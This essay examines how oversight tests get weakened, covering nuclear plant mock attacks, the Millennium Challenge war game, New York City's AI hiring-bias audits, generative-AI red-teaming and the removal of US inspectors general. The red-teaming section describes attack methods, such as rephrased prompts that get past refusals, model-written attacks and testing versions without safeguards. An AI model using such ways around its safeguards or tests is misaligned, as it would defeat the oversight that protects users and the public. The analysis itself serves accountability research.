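The earlier exercises were much easier to pass. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, examined the reports on 80 NRC evaluations from 1991 to 2001, when each plant was evaluated roughly once every eight years. In 29 of the evaluations, the guards lost to the attackers at least once.

Plants had up to 12 months' notice of the exercises, which many used to add guards, fences or training. Of the plants whose NRC reports recorded such preparations, 22 per cent lost at least one exercise, compared with 54 per cent of those counted as relying on their normal security plans. The plants that prepared may have been better run anyway, so the preparations may not explain the whole gap. But the reports missed many of the extra guards. An NRC official told GAO that plants used more guards than their security plans required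 in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, on average 80 per cent more. Some of the plants counted as relying on their normal plans therefore probably had extra guards too, and the loss rate on an ordinary day may be higher than 54 per cent.

The attackers were off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in seeing the plant's guards win. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, so referees had to decide who had been hit. In one exercise, the referees could not tell when someone had "fired" a weapon.

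The NRC also never tested several features of its own design basis threat. The official in charge said that including them would have let the attackers win too often, which might have ended the programme. His worry may have been realistic, since the exercises were voluntary and depended on the plants' cooperation. But his explanation means that the NRC made the test easier partly to keep the failure rate acceptable.

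A plant could also remove the extra defences after the exercise, because the NRC could hold it only to its official security plan, which did not include them. In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for an exercise, but it completed only eight more evaluations before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

There were good reasons to give plants some notice, but not a year's. NRC officials argued that an exercise that was too realistic and came without warning could end with someone being shot, according to CBS News. A plant also needs time to arrange a second team of guards. The redesigned programme later managed with ten weeks' notice. Safety also didn't require plants to strengthen their defences for the day of the exercise.

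The NRC objected that GAO's report was "of a historical nature" and ignored improvements since 2001. GAO replied that most of those improvements concerned security at the plants, whereas its report was about how the NRC checked that security.

### Guards who saw the plans

GAO cited the Department of Energy as a better model. The department's rules called for a mock attack on each of its own nuclear sites every year. The attackers were trained and usually used laser weapons, and the exercises often tested threats beyond the official maximum. If a site improved its defences for an exercise, it had to keep the improvements.

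Mock attacks are a poor test if the defenders know the plan. On 26 June 2003 the Department of Energy (DOE) tested the guards at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons. According to DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the test was supposed to supply realistic data for the site's security plan, but two guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly beforehand. The inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

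This was probably not the first time. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the inspectors' examples of what guards had learned before tests in earlier years, including which building and wall the attackers would go for, what their target was and whether they would stage a diversion.

Wackenhut, which supplied the guards, called the findings "old news" that "may or may not have occurred". A company executive acknowledged that two supervisors had seen the plans the day before, but said they were standing in for two absent colleagues who had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier. This is a poor defence, because it suggests that more supervisors knew the plans. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the site rated Wackenhut's work "outstanding" for the period that included the test and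 paid it $2.2 million in award fees.

Y-12 had a similar problem with a written test in 2012. Officials sent the questions to the site's main contractor to check for accuracy. The contractor forwarded them to a manager at the guard company, who passed them to two officers. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that none of the three was authorised to see the test. Test writers may need help from people who know the site to make a test realistic, and those people often work with the guards.

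### One company on both sides

When the NRC redesigned its own exercises, it wanted properly trained attackers. In December 2003 its staff gave the commissioners five options, including a team of NRC employees or contractors and a team drawn from the industry. The commissioners chose the industry team. The staff thought hiring 40 people of their own would take too long, and that guards who had spent two or three years as attackers would return to their plants with useful skills. Industry representatives worried that a single permanent team would become so good at attacking plants that it exceeded the design basis threat.

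In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gave the contract to carry out the mock attacks to Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut would please a customer by going easy on a plant it guarded, and might embarrass a competitor by attacking another plant harder.

Wackenhut answered that the NRC designed and judged the exercises, and that any experienced security firm would have had the same conflict. It agreed to three controls. The head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive rather than to the head of its guard business, the team would include guards from other companies, and no member would attack the plant where they worked.

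The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found these steps reasonable but limited. They were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. The attack team was supposed to report only to the chief executive, but an institute official admitted that he had to take the chief executive's word for this. Even if it did, the chief executive was still responsible for both businesses. The inspectors also learned that an employee on loan to the institute might have leaked the date of an exercise to a plant. In March 2006 the manager whose job was to keep the two businesses separate moved to an operations post within Wackenhut.

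The inspectors, however, watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that guards knew the scenarios in advance. NRC contractors followed the attackers throughout, and inspectors knew how long each guard should take to respond, so a guard who arrived suspiciously early might reveal a leak. One commissioner pointed out that the old system, in which plants used their own staff as attackers, had a worse conflict of interest.

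The Department of Energy had also offered to provide attackers, but the NRC's staff left this offer out of their written options. The inspectors thought the staff should have included it. But the department would probably have hired a Wackenhut subsidiary, so accepting the offer would not have entirely stopped the company from being on both sides of the mock attacks.

### What the 2005 law changed

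The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the exercises compulsory. The NRC must hold them at least every three years, simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable" and report the results to Congress. It must also reduce conflicts of interest, but only as far as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate", so the NRC decides how independent the attackers should be.

The Act and the 2004 redesign addressed several of GAO's criticisms. The exercises became more frequent, the attackers received training, and lasers largely replaced rubber guns. Failures are now rare. Of the 33 exercises the NRC held in 2025, including those at a fuel facility, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC recorded no more than two ineffective exercises in any year from 2018 to 2025.

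The low failure rate could be due to the stronger defences plants have put in place since 2001, or to scenarios that avoid the most difficult attacks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the scenarios are secret, so these results do not show on their own that plants are safer than in the 1990s. The consequences of failure were also mild. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise in those eight years "Green", its lowest level of significance, so plants had to correct the problem but faced no further action once they had.

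### The changes of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC, and its staff looked for ways to reduce the burden of inspections. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. Losing an exercise would no longer count as a finding against the plant, although the plant would still have to correct weaknesses. Plants could also write the detailed attack scenario. The NRC would still choose the targets, directions of attack and features of the threat to test, and would have to approve the finished scenario.

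The commissioners approved these changes on 2 April 2026. They also kept a cut that had taken effect in January, from two NRC-run exercises per inspection to one, with the NRC also inspecting an exercise run by the plant. The staff had wanted to return to two, warning that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. According to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC's role will be limited to observing one plant-run exercise, and it will move away from providing the attackers and laser equipment.

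Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the plants' new role in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic because "they know their facilities better than we do." He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. NRC staff say time-outs and other artificial features can make a plant's performance look worse than it is, and the industry says dropping pass-fail grading will make oversight more constructive.

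Groom is right that plants know their weak points best, but they could just as easily use that knowledge to design exercises that avoid them. The NRC could instead interview plant staff and write the scenario itself. The case for dropping the labels is also weak. A "Green" finding was not a severe punishment, and the main loss is to the public record, because the NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer include the number of exercises the guards failed.

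The staff acknowledged some of these problems. The drawbacks they listed included that the NRC's oversight might seem less direct and that plants might seem less accountable for fixing weaknesses.

They also plan to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that caps how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine. They argue that the cap will limit attacks to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It could be harmless if the NRC held exercises often and varied the features. With one exercise every three years, a plant might go a decade without being tested against some of the tactics it is supposed to withstand.

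### Millennium Challenge 2002

The Millennium Challenge war game raised the same problem more openly. The US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on it in the summer of 2002 to test new ideas about warfare against an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team.

Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans could not intercept them. Expecting an attack, he struck first with missiles and small boats, and in the simulation he sank more than a dozen American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet and restarted the game. They required the red team to expose some of its air defences so the Americans could destroy them, and stopped it from shooting at certain aircraft carrying troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted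 the outcome.

The organisers replied that the game had other purposes. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their part in it, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving the fleet gave them 13 more days of experiment. That was a good reason to restart the game, but it did not justify treating the American victory that followed as evidence that the new ideas worked. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its final report that the limits on the red team had become so tight that the end state was scripted. The organisers could have kept the first result as the finding of the test and described the rest as training.

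### Questions that expose a protected test

A test is protected if its conditions shield the reviewed body from failure. Outsiders can often recognise a protected test without seeing the secret details, and they can use the same questions to check a mock raid or a red-team test of an AI model.

Auditors can start by asking who knew the scenario, and when. Defenders often have to know the date but seldom the target. The organisers should be able to list everyone who saw the plan, so that auditors can compare that list with the people who took part in the defence.

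It also matters who set the rules and what they left out. Some limits prevent injuries, while others keep the defenders from losing, and organisers may call both safety measures. If they can't explain what danger a limit avoids, it is probably there to help the defenders. Testers should also say which realistic attacks they never tried.

The organisers should write down before the test what would count as failure. If they change the definition halfway through, they should report the results under both versions. They should not report "everyone learned something" as a result, because it would be true however badly the defence performed.

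Finally, somebody should check what happened after a plant failed a mock attack. A serious programme fixes the weakness and repeats the same attack against the plant's everyday defences. If no plant ever fails, the organisers can create a weakness, such as a disabled alarm that a guard secretly covers, and see whether the attackers find it.

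## Bias audits and red-team tests of AI systems

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias, but it does not define what result counts as failing. The city enacted the law in 2021, and in July 2023 it became the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score CVs or rank candidates. Employers in the city who use one must have an independent auditor check every year whether its results differ by sex or race. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. Violations can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

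An independent auditor has no financial stake in the employer or in the tool's success. But the employer still picks and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat once did. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, mostly about the auditor's job, and found that they disagreed about what independence means. Some saw no conflict in also advising the companies they audited. Two who prepared companies for audits thought an independent auditor should give no advice, so they did not call themselves auditors. Two others pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. A few employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor.

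### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

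Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool gets 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

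Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio between the groups is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's. An honest auditor could follow the rules exactly and never report this difference.

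Missing data can also change the result. Suppose that in the first example another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and that all 50 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced only 40 of 150 women, and their ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent.

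### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law only covers a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a program's score more heavily than the interview therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same program but says it weighs the two equally does not. Outsiders cannot easily check how hiring managers actually use the score.

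Groves and colleagues found that software vendors lobbied for a narrower definition while the city was writing its rules. Civil society groups wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Employers could then largely define their own duties, much as Edelman found in civil rights law.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

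About 95 per cent of these employers had published no audit, but the researchers could not tell how many of them had broken the law. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the report somewhere obscure or decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this inability to count non-compliant employers "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

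An employer that gets a bad result has a good reason to keep it private. A federal regulator or a rejected candidate's lawyer could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

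Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly good results. Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53 per cent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. But some employers evidently do publish unflattering figures, so selective publication cannot fully explain why so few of the ratios were low.

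### Audits that could hardly find bias

Some of the published audits were nearly incapable of finding bias. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used it. In some of these, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so a tool that rejected every woman in real life would still look fair. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

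Audits that use real data can be uninformative too. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let an audit exclude certain periods if it discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

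Auditors also have trouble getting the data. The vendor usually has it, but the law binds only the employer, and some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share it. One employer had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

The law has had some good effects. One interviewee saw it as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. Some auditors said the work had made clients document their systems and think about bias. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, partly because the human recruiters who replace the tools may be no fairer.

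### The state checks the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. This works badly because a rejected candidate may not know that software was involved, let alone whether the law covered it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

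The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial. But the violations were only potential because an auditor looking at an employer's website has to guess whether the law applies.

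According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the promise is plausible. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not make them better at finding bias or require employers to act on bad results.

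The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### Red-teaming with no fixed test

Local Law 144's formula is too narrow, but red-teaming by AI developers has almost the opposite problem. A red team can test almost anything, for any length of time, and its employer decides what to publish.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some had a narrow purpose, such as finding risks to national security, but more had the broad aim of finding "harmful" behaviour. Some companies ran one round of tests, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next.

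The testers also had very different access. Members of the public and paid online workers had limited time and could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Experts usually had more time, and some could test a version without its safeguards. In other exercises, language models wrote the attacks, which allowed far more attempts. But the software that judged the answers could detect only the kinds of offensive language in its training data.

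These choices affected the results. Testers with little time kept returning to the same risk because harmful answers were easy to get, and they left harder risks untested. A large number of successful attacks could therefore come from a narrow test. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. For one of these, the developer released all 38,961 attacks for others to use in testing their own models.

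Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming can be useful but presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that does little to protect anyone. They based this on what companies had disclosed. The companies may have done better tests in private, but the public cannot rely on tests it knows nothing about.

### Why developers want flexibility

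Developers have good reasons not to fix the scope of a red-team test too tightly. Nobody can list every way a new model might go wrong, and developers hope a broad brief will lead testers to try things the developers had not thought of. They also have reason not to publish every successful prompt, because doing so would help attackers. Feffer and colleagues cite an older argument from computer security that people share less about possible weaknesses if they see a red team as an audit.

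These reasons support leaving the testers free to choose their methods, but not leaving open what would count as a serious failure. A developer could let its red team search wherever it likes and still write down beforehand that certain findings, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent, would delay the release.

Red teams may also fail because of how companies treat them. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, contractors, product managers and university researchers. They found that companies marginalised some vulnerable red-teamers and seldom designed tests around the product's users, and that subtle harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They blame resistance within organisations, inertia and "mediocracy" (rule by the mediocre).

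More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. A beginner is probably more likely to work through a list of known attacks than to ask what the list leaves out. But the sample is small and comes from one country, so conditions at American developers could be better or worse. The interviews also do not measure how many faults the companies missed.

### Published test reports by 2026

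By 2026 some published reports gave much more detail about test conditions. METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and the outside report on the Hugging Face attack both described what access the evaluators had and what say OpenAI had over the text. Readers could use these details to judge the reviews, which they could not do for most of the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied. But the details came from outside evaluators working under negotiated terms, so they do not show that developers' own red teams had become more open.

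### Safeguards that can become paperwork

Deciding in advance what counts as failure stops a company from explaining away a bad result. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. But people will aim for whatever number the law sets. In Gujarat, auditors reported most plants just inside the pollution limit. An employer could try several time periods until one produced a ratio of 0.81, and a developer could define failure as a result too extreme for any tester to produce in a week. Someone other than the organization under review should therefore set the threshold and choose the data.

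Publishing the scope of a test and the time spent on it makes it harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough one. A finding of "no serious problems" means little if the testers had two days. But a company can list 20 risks without mentioning that its testers spent an hour on most of them. A useful report would give the hours spent on each risk and list what the team did not test. Employers also ignore disclosure rules that nobody enforces. Local Law 144 requires them to disclose when they first used a tool, yet Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86 per cent of audits.

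Companies also need to check that their fixes work. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is "performative" unless a company tracks the problems, fixes the important ones and verifies the fixes. Without that verification, the public has to take the company's word that a fix works, as it did with OpenAI's repair to the safeguards of GPT-5.5.

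A re-test that only repeats the original attacks is nearly worthless. A model can learn to refuse one prompt and still answer the same request in different words, so testers need new attacks with the same goal. New York's yearly audits have a similar weakness. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Audits that reused the same period could not show whether the tool had become less fair since the previous audit.

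A duty to respond makes a finding harder to ignore. Local Law 144 lacks one, so an employer can publish the same poor ratio every year. Under such a duty, a company should have to name the person responsible and give a deadline, or explain why it will do nothing. It should not have to fix everything, since Majumdar and colleagues accept that some risks are not worth addressing.

Even then, the only response may be a polite letter. In 2023 the Comptroller made recommendations about how New York City's own agencies use AI. A follow-up by his office found that the city had only partly carried them out by April 2026, according to City & State (2026). The city had written guidance and set up a steering committee, but some risk assessments were still voluntary and agencies still reported their own AI tools. The city's spokesman said it was reviewing the new recommendations. The follow-up was useful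 because the Comptroller compared the city's actions with his recommendations instead of counting its reply as progress.

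## Removed inspectors general and revoked AI reporting rules in the United States

New York voters elect the State Comptroller, so a city that he criticises cannot dismiss him. The inspectors general of the large federal departments have less protection, because the president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can remove them. In January 2025 Donald Trump removed 17 inspectors general in one day. Four days earlier he had revoked an order that made AI developers report the results of their red-team tests to the government.

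### What inspectors general can do

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 to expose waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal departments. An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the department's head, who normally may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. A few department heads, including the defence secretary, can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

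Eric Soskin was the Department of Transportation's inspector general until Trump removed him with the others. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025) describes the broad powers of inspectors general. They have a right to timely access to all their department's records, hire their own staff, control their own budgets and can subpoena documents from companies. Some of their investigators carry guns and make arrests. In the 2024 fiscal year, the health department's inspector general's office alone made 2,754 referrals to prosecutors.

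Inspectors general publish findings and recommendations but cannot order a department to change anything. They report to Congress twice a year through the department's head, who may add comments to the report but not alter it. An inspector general therefore has the access that special advocates and AI evaluators have to negotiate for, and is most vulnerable after the report is finished.

The 1978 Act let the president remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress what it was. In 2008 Congress required him to send the reasons in writing 30 days before the removal. Trump still removed inspectors general during his first term while citing little more than a "loss of confidence", as Law & Crime reports. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". But it still did not say which reasons were acceptable,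 so a president could comply by writing truthfully that an inspector general had embarrassed him.

### Seventeen identical emails

On 24 January 2025 the White House sent each of the 17 inspectors general the same two-sentence email, which attributed the removal to "changing priorities". All but two of the cabinet departments lost their inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to computers, networks and buildings. A Senate Democratic staff report cited by House Oversight Democrats counted 19 fired inspectors general, which may include later dismissals.

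Trump had not given Congress notice. The top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the notice and the reasons. CBS News reports that they had received no response when a judge ruled on the case eight months later.

No evidence shows that a particular finding prompted the January removals. The stated reason applied equally to the inspectors of the armed forces and of farm subsidies, so it was hardly specific to either, but it does not point to retaliation. The dismissal the next month of the inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, looks more like a response to a finding. He lost his job the day after his office reported that the administration's cuts had badly weakened the agency's ability to keep track of aid money, and the email dismissing him gave no reason.

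### Unlawful, but not reversed

Eight of the 17 sued on 12 February. They argued that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act by giving neither notice nor proper reasons, and asked for reinstatement and back pay. The government replied that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025).

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act but refused to reinstate anyone. If she reinstated the inspectors general, Trump could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. At an earlier hearing, she had also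 worried that he could put them on leave for those 30 days.

Reyes put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided another case about the president's power to dismiss officials. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that she was still setting dates for the next stage in July 2026.

Her reasoning is sound as far as the plaintiffs' jobs are concerned, because a court can restore little when the law guarantees only 30 days. But those 30 days could matter far more to Congress than to the official, who could use them to finish a report or warn a committee about an investigation likely to be dropped. Mark Lee Greenblatt, the removed inspector general of the Interior Department, who did not join the lawsuit, told Government Executive (2025) that the finding of illegality mattered in itself. The finding put the violation on record but did not stop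 Trump from filling the posts.

By the time of the ruling, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the plaintiffs' agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one. His nominee for the Labor Department was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. A former politician can be an honest auditor, but a president who chooses both when to create a vacancy and who fills it can easily capture the office. The Senate could have refused to confirm anyone until Trump explained the removals.

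The offices kept conducting routine audits. In July 2026, for example, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), which covers the Pentagon, published reviews of air traffic control staffing and information security. But these reports can't show which investigations the office decided not to open.

### The privacy board

Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programmes, including the surveillance of foreigners' communications under Section 702. This left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board no longer had the quorum it needed to act as a body.

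Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Members serve six-year terms, and LeBlanc's was due to run until 2028, but the law does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton still ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, reasoning that removal at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

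An appeals court suspended his decision six weeks later. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges held that Congress must state a limit on removal in "very clear and explicit language". Courts have sometimes inferred a limit for bodies that decide legal cases, but the board only analyses and advises. The judges also rejected the argument that the board could not do its job without a quorum.

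The case was still undecided when another panel heard it in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the removed members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause from its law. The original law had said that members served at the president's pleasure, so the deletion is decent evidence that Congress wanted the board to be more independent. But Congress did not add a sentence saying whether the president could remove members, which would have settled the matter.

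The board's staff kept publishing. In April 2026, while Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702, they issued PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it". The board replied that it was following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024 for working without a quorum.

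Williams did not necessarily yield to pressure. In 2023 the board's Democratic majority recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' messages, and Williams disagreed. After Trump removed that majority, the only remaining member was Williams, who already viewed the programme more favourably.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court then made it much harder for Congress to protect such officials. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let the president remove her only "for cause", meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed her without claiming any of these.

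The Court had upheld the same protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about another FTC commissioner, but it overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Dozens of boards rely on similar clauses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it for him. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, as the FTC does by issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court.

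The majority did not define executive power any further. It treated the Federal Reserve as a special case, and ruled the same day that Trump could not yet dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The three dissenters asked why only agencies that set monetary policy should escape the rule, and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

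Inspectors general have never been protected from removal without cause, and Congress probably can't give them that protection now, since they subpoena companies and investigate private citizens. The constitutional case for protecting the privacy board's members is stronger because the board has no power over private parties, but its statute doesn't explicitly require cause for removal.

Anyone designing a federal reviewer of AI therefore faces a tradeoff between legal power and independence. An agency that could force developers to hand over test results would be acting against private parties, so the president could probably remove its leaders at will. Congress might be able to protect members of an advisory body from removal, but developers could ignore the body's requests.

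Lower-ranking officials may keep more protection than their bosses. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor with "outstanding" reviews. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he rejected the claim that Congress could not limit such removals. That protection may not last, since a full federal appeals court had agreed in June to hear a separate challenge to firings that the administration based on the president's constitutional powers (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

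### The AI reporting order

The AI rules were easier to remove than any of these officials. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered the most powerful AI models that could threaten national security. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, these were mainly models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

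Developers had to tell the government about their plans to train such models and their measures to protect the finished ones from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, including whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

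The reporting rule was a modest safeguard, because developers ran the tests themselves and the government could not use the rule to block a release. But a company with an alarming result could not lawfully keep it from the government. Critics thought Biden had stretched a law about wartime supplies to regulate software, and that the computing threshold was a poor measure of danger. These objections were serious, and Congress could have addressed them by passing a narrower reporting requirement.

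Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. The general explanation for the revocations did not discuss AI testing. Three days later, a new order described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation but did not specify how the government would learn of dangerous test results in future. The government had not published the developers' reports, so outsiders can't tell how much information it lost.

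### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set it up inside its standards agency to test advanced models and write guidance. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". Its new mandate was to be industry's main contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also examine foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

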